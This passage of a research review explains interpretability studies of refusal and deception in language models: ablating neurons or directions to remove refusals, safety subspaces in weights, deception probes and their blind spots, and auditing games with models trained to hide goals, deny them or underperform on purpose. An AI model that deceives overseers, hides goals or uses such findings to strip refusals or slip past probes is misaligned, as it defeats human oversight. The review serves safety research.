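The two directions have a cosine similarity of 1/2, which is typical of the real directions. Steering with either one at strength α adds α/√2 to the component along *u*, so both have the same effect on whether the network refuses. They differ only in what they add along *s*₁ or *s*₂, which affects how the network refuses.

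Now suppose the researcher removes *r*₁. A category 1 request lies entirely along *r*₁, so nothing is left and the network answers. For a category 2 request, the remaining activation is

(*u* + *s*₂) − (*u* + *s*₁)/2 = *u*/2 − *s*₁/2 + *s*₂.

The component along *u* has fallen from 1 to 0.5, which is still above the threshold of 0.4, so the network refuses. If the signal had started out weaker for some category 2 requests, it would have fallen below the threshold for them, and the network would have refused only part of the category. This is roughly what happened when Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction.

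The model can also explain why some directions needed stronger steering. A direction with a smaller component along *u* needs a larger α to add the same amount to the refusal signal.

But removing *r*₁ from the small model ends all refusals in category 1, so the model doesn't explain why removing most of Gemma's single-category directions had so little effect. Gemma may have several routes to refusal, or its later layers may restore the signal through self-repair. The directions might also represent the style of a refusal that other parts of the network have already triggered.

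### Shared and specialised latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the shared and separate parts. They scored each latent by how much more often it was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. Steering with a combination of a category's ten highest-scoring latents also increased refusal of both harmful and harmless prompts, while steering with random latents had much weaker effects.

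To measure how much the categories overlap, the researchers listed the 1,000 highest-scoring latents for each category, out of 16,384 in each of three layers of Gemma. They report that 878 to 893 latents, depending on the layer, appeared in all 11 lists. These figures cannot be right, because every pair of lists must share any latent that appears in all 11, and some pairs have only 731 to 787 latents in common.

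Even so, the lists share far more latents than the 61 or so that two random lists of this length would have in common. One reason may be that most categories were compared with the same harmless prompts, which would push some of the same latents up every list. The lists are also 100 times longer than the sets used for steering, so many of the shared latents may contribute little to refusal.

Other latents appeared on only a few lists. Some responded to requests for pictures or for translations of audio, and others to requests for threats or harassment. A language model labelled each latent from the prompts that activated it most, and the label could depend on which prompts the researchers supplied. The model labelled one latent as detecting requests with missing or external content when given prompts from every category, but as detecting requests for malware and for help exposing people's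 private information when given only prompts about crime. The latent may be polysemantic, or the labels may mostly describe the prompts supplied. In either case, an auditor who saw only the second label would not expect the latent to respond to a request with a missing attachment.

### Neurons whose removal reduces refusal

Although a direction can run through thousands of neurons, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for refusal in single neurons in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They searched ten models that accept images as well as text, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, for neurons that distinguished refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. They then tested whether each neuron affected refusal more than randomly chosen controls did. They repeated the search with the neurons they had already found switched off, because networks can have backup neurons that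 take over only when others are disabled (self-repair).

Each model had 48 to 130 of these safety neurons, about 0.01% of its neurons. Most were in MLP blocks in the middle layers. Ablating them reduced refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on requests from another source.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the prompts. In a further test using direct harmful requests, some accompanied by images, ablating the neurons reduced refusal from 93% to 6% in one model but only from 98% to 90% in another. The researchers compared individual neurons with random controls, but they did not report the effect of ablating random sets as large as the ones they found.

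The ablations had little effect on other abilities. In the seven models tested on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, scores changed by no more than 0.3 points. Perplexity rose by at most 7.4%. This suggests that the neurons are fairly specific to refusal, but the ablation method probably also limited the side effects. The researchers held each neuron at its average activity on harmless requests, so its activity may have changed little on harmless test questions.

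In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026), Kazemi and colleagues found that in models from two families, even a single neuron can control whether the model refuses a request.

### Losing the words or losing the decision

Ablating safety neurons might stop a model from using its usual refusal phrases without changing its decision to refuse. This is a particular concern with Li and colleagues' method, which measured how much each neuron changed the probability that the answer would begin with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". It could therefore have selected neurons that help produce those words.

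To check, they compared two measures of refusal after ablation. One counted stock phrases, and the other relied on a language model to judge whether the response really refused. The results for four of the ten models, on 200 requests, show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model | Fall in stock phrases | Fall in judged refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 22.5 points | 21 points |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 21.5 points | 15 points |
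| Qwen3.5 9B | 30.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5 points | 2 points |

In the smallest model, the phrases and the refusals disappeared together. Gemma stopped using many of the phrases but usually still refused in other words. But on a different set of 472 requests, Gemma's use of the phrases and its refusals fell by nearly the same amount. The same neurons may therefore mostly affect wording on some prompts and the decision to refuse on others.

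The reductions of 9 to 33 points come from the judge, so they are not just an effect of counting phrases. But they do not show that every neuron on a model's list contributes to the decision, because some could affect only the words.

### Refusing a harmful image

The search was much less successful when the harm was in an image. Li and colleagues paired each image with the same neutral question, so only the image could make the request harmful. They found zero to nine neurons per model. Ablating these neurons often reduced refusal on similar images but had no consistent effect on images from other sources.

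Ablating the neurons found with text reduced refusal of harmful images paired with the neutral question by about 20 points on average. Some refusals of images therefore seem to depend on the same neurons as refusals of text. The rest may depend on many neurons that each contribute too little for the search to detect.

Li and colleagues also removed sets of directions chosen to separate harmful from harmless inputs. For text, removing 50 directions reduced refusal only slightly more than removing five, but for images, the effect kept growing as they removed more. They conclude that text safety is concentrated in about five directions. But in Qwen2.5-VL, the model on which they also tested random directions, removing the five text directions reduced refusal by 5 points, compared with 1 point for random ones. Most of that model's refusals remained, so those five directions do not account for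 its refusal of text.

### Parts shared with helpfulness

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that the neurons most important for safety overlap substantially with those most important for helpfulness. The two behaviours require different patterns of activity in the shared neurons. This could explain why training a model to be safer sometimes makes it less helpful.

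Their result does not necessarily conflict with the small losses that Li and colleagues found. Multiple-choice questions test knowledge, which a model could keep while becoming worse at following instructions. The methods also differ. Holding a neuron at its average activity on harmless requests may preserve enough of its usual pattern for ordinary tasks, whereas safety training can change how the neuron responds to all inputs.

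Steering can do more harm to a model's general performance because it adds the same signal to every input. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified latents linked to refusal in the small language model Phi-3 Mini. The model became better at resisting attempts to get around its safety training, but it performed worse overall, even on harmless inputs unrelated to refusal. The latents might serve other functions, or the added signal might have disturbed later layers that normally receive it only on harmful requests.

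### A route from detection to refusal

The components that recognise a harmful request can differ from those that produce the refusal. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for separate stages in six models, using pairs of prompts that differed by one word. They found attention heads that attended more to the harmful word, neurons that carried a safety signal, and later heads that contributed to the refusal. Removing the detection heads or the neurons weakened the signal from the refusal heads, while removing random components had little effect.

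That result could also arise if an earlier part of the network controlled both the detection heads and the refusal heads. Chu and colleagues therefore copied only the detection heads' output from a harmless prompt into the matching harmful one. In five models, this removed 20 to 35% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution between the two prompts. Copying the output from the harmful prompt into the harmless one created 39 to 71% of the difference. In Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%.

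This is good evidence that the detection heads influence the refusal heads in five of the models. Other routes probably matter too, since copying the detection heads' output from the harmless prompt left at least 65% of the difference in place. The test measured an internal signal, not whether the model refused. The researchers chose refusal heads whose output resembled the model's activity while it was writing refusals, so some of these heads may mainly affect wording.

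Strengthening the identified parts increased the average share of safe responses to one kind of adversarial prompt from 43% to about 70%. Average accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7 points. Five of the six models also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, by 7 to 17 points. The parts therefore influence refusal but do not respond only to real harm.

### Testing for a safety subspace in the weights

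Safety training changes a model's weights, so those changes might reveal where safety is located. This matters to developers because further training can weaken a model's safety, even on harmless data. Some proposed defences depend on safety occupying its own subspace, a set of directions in the weights that developers can protect while training the rest of the model. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a subspace exists in five models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

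The researchers began with the difference between a model's weights before and after its developer's alignment training. They used singular value decomposition to break each matrix of differences into directions, ranked by how much of the change they account for. The top *k* directions form the candidate safety subspace. In a second version of the test, the researchers used the weight changes from training a model only to give safe responses.

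They then trained the aligned model further, either on maths problems or on unsafe answers. Let Δ be the resulting change in the weights, and let *P* be the matrix that projects a change onto the candidate subspace. The change splits exactly into two pieces:

Δ = *P*Δ + (*I* − *P*)Δ,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The researchers could add just one piece to the aligned model and measure both its harmfulness and its accuracy at maths. If the subspace were specific to safety, the change from unsafe training should lie mostly inside it and the change from maths training mostly outside.

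The changes showed no such pattern. The share of Δ inside the subspace, measured by the sum of its squared entries, grew in proportion to the number of directions. This share was about the same for maths and unsafe answers, and no larger than for random subspaces with the same number of directions.

The candidate subspace affected behaviour more than random ones did. In Llama 2 7B, unsafe training raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the weight change in the top half of the alignment directions preserved 52% of this increase, compared with 25% for a random half. For maths, the top half preserved 60% of the gain in accuracy and a random half preserved 50%. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along the top directions has a large effect on behaviour, whether useful or harmful. In this model, these directions seem to matter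 more for harmfulness than for maths, though the maths scores are rounded too coarsely to be strong evidence.

### Why harmfulness and usefulness fell together

The researchers next trained models on a mixture of maths problems and unsafe answers. They then removed the part of the resulting change that lay in the candidate subspace, to see whether the models could keep their new maths skill without the harmful behaviour. Removing more directions reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. Removing the top alignment directions reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random ones did, but it damaged maths accuracy more.

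One would expect this if both kinds of learning used the same directions. Suppose training teaches a model maths and unsafe answers through the same 100 directions, and each direction contributes equally to both. Removing any 30 then eliminates 30% of both the maths and the unsafe behaviour. To remove only the unsafe behaviour, a developer would have to find directions that contribute to it but not to maths.

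Usefulness here means the maths skill the model gained from the extra training. In the two models tested on MMLU, scores stayed almost constant whichever directions the researchers removed. The trade-off was therefore between safety and newly learned skills rather than general ability.

The candidate subspace might simply have been the wrong one. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the changes from different kinds of training directly. For each change, they selected the leading directions that accounted for a chosen share of its total size. If the two sets have *k* and *l* directions, all of unit length and orthogonal within each set, then

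overlap = (sum of the squared dot products between the two sets) / (the smaller of *k* and *l*).

The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are orthogonal and 1 if one contains the other. In a space with *d* dimensions, random subspaces have an average overlap of max(*k*, *l*)/*d*. The floor and a wall of a room, for example, are perpendicular planes that share one line, so their overlap is 1/2. This is less than the average of 2/3 for two random planes in three dimensions.

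All the changes overlapped more than random subspaces would. The largest overlap was between maths training and unsafe training. If safety had its own subspace, the largest should have been between alignment training and unsafe training, which push safety in opposite directions. This may be partly because maths and unsafe training both started from the same aligned model and used similar settings, whereas alignment training started from the original model and was much broader. But in the models trained only for safety, the largest overlap was between maths and safety training, which a common starting point cannot explain.

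The weight tests gave similar results when the researchers used another method of safety training and when they examined layers separately. The researchers studied only linear subspaces, so they cannot rule out a more complicated separation. The findings also do not apply to models whose developers imposed a separation during training, as in gradient routing.

### Whether the results contradict each other

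The finding that ablating about a hundred neurons can sharply reduce refusal is compatible with safety having no subspace of its own. Li and colleagues tested whether a finished model needs certain neurons to refuse, while Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether developers can separate changes that affect safety from changes that teach a new skill. A neuron can be necessary for refusal even if maths training also changes its weights.

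The methods also differ in scale. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by their share of the total change in the weights. A small change to the weights of a hundred neurons could have a large effect on refusal without ranking near the top. Their test is therefore strong evidence that preserving the largest alignment changes does not protect safety, but weaker evidence against the existence of a small safety mechanism among much larger changes.

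The same applies to their comparison of activations, where two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with maths problems. If a refusal direction accounts for 1% of the total size of a model's activations, the leading directions that account for 90% could leave it out completely. Two sets of prompts could then have the same leading subspace but differ consistently along the refusal direction.

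Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering can control refusal in a particular model, but they reject the stronger claim that the steering directions form a stable subspace that serves only safety and survives further training. Joad and colleagues' results support this distinction. They found many directions that could produce refusal, and removing their safety direction also affected refusals unrelated to safety.

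Researchers could connect the two kinds of experiment by locating a model's safety neurons, training the model further, and checking whether changes to those neurons account for any loss of safety. Related studies give mixed results on whether freezing parts of a network preserves safety. Ponkshe and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues, who found small regions of the weights whose removal weakened safety. Freezing those regions during further training was not enough to preserve safety, but other researchers report that freezing selected layers does help. If training elsewhere in the network can weaken refusal, an auditor could not conclude that a model would still refuse just because its known safety neurons had not changed.

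## Probes that read deception from many components at once

An auditor may be able to tell whether a model is lying without finding the components that produce the lie. A probe can combine thousands of activations into one score, which may separate lies from honest answers even when no single component does. Published results for deception probes range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, sometimes for the same probe on different tests.

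### Training and scoring a probe

Much of the recent work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, start from the same method and describe it step by step. Researchers instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They then insert a factual statement as the model's reply, using the same statement with both instructions. For each token of the reply, they record the activation *h* at one layer and fit a classifier that computes

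score = *w*·*h* + *b*,

where the weights *w* and the constant *b* are chosen so that the deceptive instruction gives higher scores. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe might see "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. The aim is to make the probe pick up an intention to deceive rather than the falsity of a sentence. To score a new answer, they average over its tokens.

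The usual measure of a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest answers score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. An AUC of 1 means that every lie scores above every honest answer, 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 0 means that every lie scores below every honest answer.

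A probe with a high AUC can still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. If 20 of 1,000 honest answers score above every lie and the other 980 score below every lie, the AUC is 0.98. But an auditor who tolerates false alarms on only 1% of honest answers would have to set the threshold too high to catch any lies. Real probes can have a milder version of this problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by models that use tools, a probe for falsified information had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 57% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 19% at 1%.

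The threshold is also easy to set wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens instead of from each answer's average score. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive answers caught on a role-playing test from 96% to 73%. The AUC would not change, since moving a threshold doesn't reorder the answers. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, the corrected probe would still raise about 14 false alarms for every lie it caught.

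### Adding up weak signals

A probe can detect deception that is spread across many components because it can add up many weak signals. Suppose lying shifts each entry of the residual stream by a tenth of that entry's standard deviation, and the noise in different entries is independent. Summing *n* entries multiplies the shift by *n* but the noise by only √*n*, so lies and honest answers are 0.1√*n* standard deviations apart. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUC is 0.53 for one entry, 0.76 for 100 entries and 0.99 for 1,000.

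| Entries combined | Separation in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 2,500 | 5 | above 0.999 |

A probe combines many entries, each of which would look unremarkable to an auditor who tested it alone. Neuroscientists use the same principle to decode a task from hundreds of prefrontal neurons with mixed selectivity. The gain from combining entries is usually smaller than in the table because real noise is partly shared between them. The residual stream suits a probe well because every earlier component writes to it.

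### One probe on ten tests

A probe trained on one kind of deception can fail on others, which suggests that models don't represent all deception in the same way. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten sets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B, and its average AUC was 0.689. The AUC was 0.984 on a game in which the model tried to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned.

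Probes trained separately for each test did far better, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two groups, although the general probe missed much of it. Some of that information may have been specific to each test, such as its subject matter or wording, so these scores don't show that there was a clean deception signal in every test.

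The researchers then wrote new pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including evasion, bluffing and concealment. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements. The best single probe had an average AUC of 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a test's data, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance.

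Gemma seems to have several overlapping deception signals rather than 16 separate ones, and the standard probe captures them unevenly. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. On artificial examples of each type of deception, the matching probe ranked among the top three for only half of the types.

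The standard probe sometimes flags honest answers as deceptive. In one case, the prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation. The model answered truthfully about software problems in the 737 MAX, and the standard probe flagged the answer, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

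### Many directions and more complex probes

Researchers can also study the variety of deception signals by removing one and checking whether others remain. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. The probes' accuracy was near chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70 to 80% in larger ones and exceeded 90% in a version trained to reason. It was highest about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

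The researchers then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions that carried information about deception in a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in two larger models.

This procedure can find many directions even if there is only one signal. Suppose the signal lies along a direction *u*, but noise in the training data leads the first probe to a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to *u*. Removing that direction leaves √(1 − 0.9²), or 44%, of the signal, which may be enough to train another probe. Arguing for a wrong answer on request may also not be true deception, as Boxo and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the directions might instead represent a weak argument or an unusual conclusion.

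A more complex probe might find a pattern that linear probes miss. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared several probe designs in a model with 24 billion parameters, using training data that included outright fabrications. The quadratic probe in the table can use products of activations as well as weighted sums. The last column gives a rough upper limit, from a probe trained on half of the test data and applied after a follow-up question.

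| Deception tested | Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading the user about what the model is | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Giving wrong answers in a dangerous context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a dangerous task | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The more complex probes did not perform better overall. In a separate comparison on Gemma 2 27B, probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents performed about as well as probes trained on ordinary activations. When the researchers trained linear probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations alone, the type that worked best depended on the test and the layer, and training on all three was never best. They used only 1,000 training examples, so the results are weak evidence about what complex probes could learn from more data.

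An AUC of 0.13 is informative, since reversing the scores would turn it into 0.87, but an auditor would have to know in advance when to reverse them. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way from a plain fabrication. The probe may instead have learned some other property, such as cooperation with the user, which usually goes with honesty but did not in this test.

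### Probes that track obedience

There is direct evidence that deception probes learn properties other than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses tests in which the truthful answer breaks an instruction. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format. A probe for truth should score "(13)" as more truthful.

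On Llama 3.3 70B, a version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUC of 0.17 for ranking true answers above false ones, so it usually ranked the false answer, which obeyed the instruction, above the true one. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below 0.5, and the exception scored 0 on a different test. The training method may explain these results. A true statement obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to deceive, so a probe trained on such pairs of instructions can measure obedience instead of truth.

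The same weakness appeared when models played characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The Goldowsky-Dill probe did fairly well (0.86) when the false answers came from the character and the true ones from an ordinary assistant. Its score fell to 0.44 when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer distinguished true answers from false ones.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on data that included questions the model had instructions to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 on the characters and 1.000 on the test with brackets. Better training data therefore fixed failures that might have looked like evidence of several kinds of deception. It is unlikely to have fixed all of them, because the researchers found another probe that passed their tests for confusion in Gemma 4 but still scored only 0.17 on the characters.

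### Labelling what a model believes

Every AUC depends on which answers are labeled as lies, and that depends on what the speaker believes. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat, it is unclear whose belief counts. Von Klinski and colleagues call the answer a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. But Cooney and colleagues warn that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. If it does, a probe would be right not to flag the answer.

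Models that researchers have trained to lie raise a similar problem. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Asking a model about itself is not always reliable either. When asked about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, Llama 3.3 70B, without any special training, confessed to them in 17.5 to 20% of its answers. Factual labels can also be wrong, and an automated check disagreed with the labels on 34% of the supposed lies in one dataset about hazardous subjects.

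To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answers. One kind believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence about the user into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. In new situations where gender was relevant, the two versions of this model acted on the belief in 60% and 78% of cases on average.

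This approach is partly circular, as the researchers point out. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect. The test also favours detectors that resemble the method used to select the lies. A judge that read the models' reasoning did best, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to make the selection.

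*Telling FIBS* looks only for knowing falsehoods, its term for statements that the model believes to be false. This definition excludes omissions and misleading truths, but includes true statements that the model wrongly believes to be false.

For training, the researchers use falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as a search result. Anyone can label these from the text, whichever model is under study. For some of the harder tests, they ask a model a question ten times under neutral conditions and keep the question only if the model always gives the same answer. They then add a hint that points to another answer. If the model switches without mentioning the hint, they label the new answer a falsehood. This assumes the hint changed what the model said and not what it believed.

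### A larger training set and wider probes

The resulting dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three-quarters come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of yes or no. Either an honest or a dishonest first answer can be followed by an honest or a false reply, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the first answer was false. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

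The researchers trained four kinds of probe, each reading six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The simplest fits a linear probe to the last token at each layer and averages the results. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the axial probe has about 7.6 million parameters, compared with 31,000 for the set of linear probes. It can use a signal that appears at different tokens and layers in different lies, so the researchers don't have to decide where to look. In one benchmark of sabotage by AI agents, the best probes reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions.

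### The same denial from two models

The hardest test is a conversation where the text gives no clue to whether the model is lying. The researchers trained a model to steer certain customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips, and to deny having this goal. They compared its false denials with the true denials of a model without the goal. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that saw only the text could not have told them apart. The axial probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials.

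Two models with different training will have somewhat different activations whether or not they lie, so this comparison alone can't show that the probe detected the lie itself. In another test, the researchers asked each of eight models about its own hidden goal and about other models' goals, and compared the answers within each model. The AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.91. The first comparison controls for the subject of the questions and the second controls for the identity of the model, so together they are good evidence that the probe responds to more than either one.

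The probes were less reliable as alarms. When false alarms were limited to at most 2% of honest answers, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, ranging from 5% to 94% across models. The researchers also tried a simpler method, asking each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing its probabilities of answering no and yes. This also had a median AUC of 0.91, and averaging the linear probes gave 0.90, so the flexible design added little on this test.

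The probe's results can depend heavily on the situation in which an auditor applies it, as the Bird Labs model shows. This model has its goal only when the prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. When the user was a customer on the free plan, the probe flagged just 2% of the model's denials. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the model may believe it has no hidden goal when it deals with free customers. An auditor who questioned it only as a free customer would probably find nothing.

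The probe's lowest AUC, 0.63, was for a model trained to give wrong answers to maths questions in English. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of this behaviour. The researchers think the model may not believe it has the goal until it sees such an example. If so, many of its denials without an example were not lies, and not flagging them was correct. But another tool for interpreting activations reached 0.80 on the same denials, which suggests the probe also missed some of the available information.

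### Why earlier probes did worse

Cooney and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with seven of these eight models. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of lies and the percentage of honest answers that a probe classifies correctly. The median for the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on models prompted to lie to 0.52 on models trained to lie. The median for their own new probe, which reads the model's reply to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

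Part of that fall comes from the threshold. A probe that catches 5% of lies and clears 99% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it gives most lies higher scores than most honest answers. Both probes still had an AUC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so they had lost much but not all of the signal. The training also seems to have made the lies harder to detect. When a model got the secret about the user's gender only from prompts, the did-you-lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

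The gap is smaller when the probes are compared by AUC on the seven shared models, with a median of 0.75 for the did-you-lie probe and 0.94 for the axial probe. *Telling FIBS* estimates how much of this gap comes from the design by using single-layer linear probes trained on the FIBS data, which had median AUCs of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deeper layers. The wider design accounts for about half of the gap when compared with the best of those layers, and all of it when compared with the worst.

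The rest could come from the training data or other differences. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on each model's answers to questions about where cities are, a much narrower set than FIBS. The two studies also used different questions and different honest comparison answers, and Cooney and colleagues averaged over an additional version of most models. In this comparison, the axial probe could also read activations that followed the model's written reasoning, which showed the hidden goal. The did-you-lie probe did slightly better on the maths model, at about 0.74 compared with 0.70. The evidence supports using broader data and reading several layers, but it doesn't show which matters more.

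### Reading a lie and finding its cause

As with decoding from cortical neurons, a probe can show that information about a lie is readable, but it can't show which parts cause the lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call a statement true or false. The probes worked whether the instructions asked for honesty or deception, and in Llama 3.1 8B they were most accurate around layer 14 of 32. Long and colleagues suspect that the model keeps the facts intact and switches its answer in later layers, but they say that probes can't prove this. Huan and colleagues had to ablate attention heads in the same model to show that lying on instruction depended on those heads.

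The probe's weights don't show which components cause the deception either. Suppose one component's activation is the lie signal plus some noise, and another's is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise. It therefore gives both components equally large weights, although the second carries no information about the lie. Ablating the second component would make the probe less accurate without making the model more honest.

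Boxo and colleagues removed a direction from recorded activations, which tests only whether other probes can still detect deception. To find out whether the model uses the direction, researchers would have to remove it while the model is running and measure how often the model still lies.

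## Trials of auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours

An auditor who examines a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour, so the auditor can't use it to check how well auditing tools work. Researchers can test the tools in an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group, which knows nothing about the training, tries to find it.

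Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first large auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue whatever the reward model (the program that scores answers during training) would rate highly, and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found it. The available techniques included sparse autoencoders. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues report in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that teams identified the objective by inspecting which latents were active.

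The game shows that latents can lead people to a hidden objective, but not how much they add to other methods. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, write that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the tools from that of the data. Four teams and one model are also too few to compare tools, and people who know the answer can't play the same game again.

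### The AuditBench models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, are visible in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and treats everyone else normally.

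The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. One method trained models to imitate answers from which the researchers had removed any admission of the behaviour. The other also penalised the original admissions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

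The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under test in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a judge model found the right behaviour among them. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 investigations per configuration.

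Some of the tools were prompting methods. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, it has the model write the next user message instead of a reply. In text completion, the model continues text that has no chat format. The researchers tested each method in a basic version and in a version where another model generated many varied prompts.

Five tools used the model's activations. Two steered the model, one with an honesty direction and the other with a direction derived from confessions. A third listed the active latents of a sparse autoencoder. A fourth, the logit lens, converted activations from an intermediate layer into predicted words. The fifth was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

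### Results by tool and by training

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools all worked by prompting. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The activation oracle and steering towards confession were the best of the tools that work on a model's internals, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

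How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table gives the average change for the five tools compared with plain chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | −3.5 points |
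| Conversations | Penalties for confessing | −3.8 points |

Each group has 14 models, so the overall average is close to zero. Honesty steering is much of the reason, since the other four tools averaged about 3 points above plain chat.

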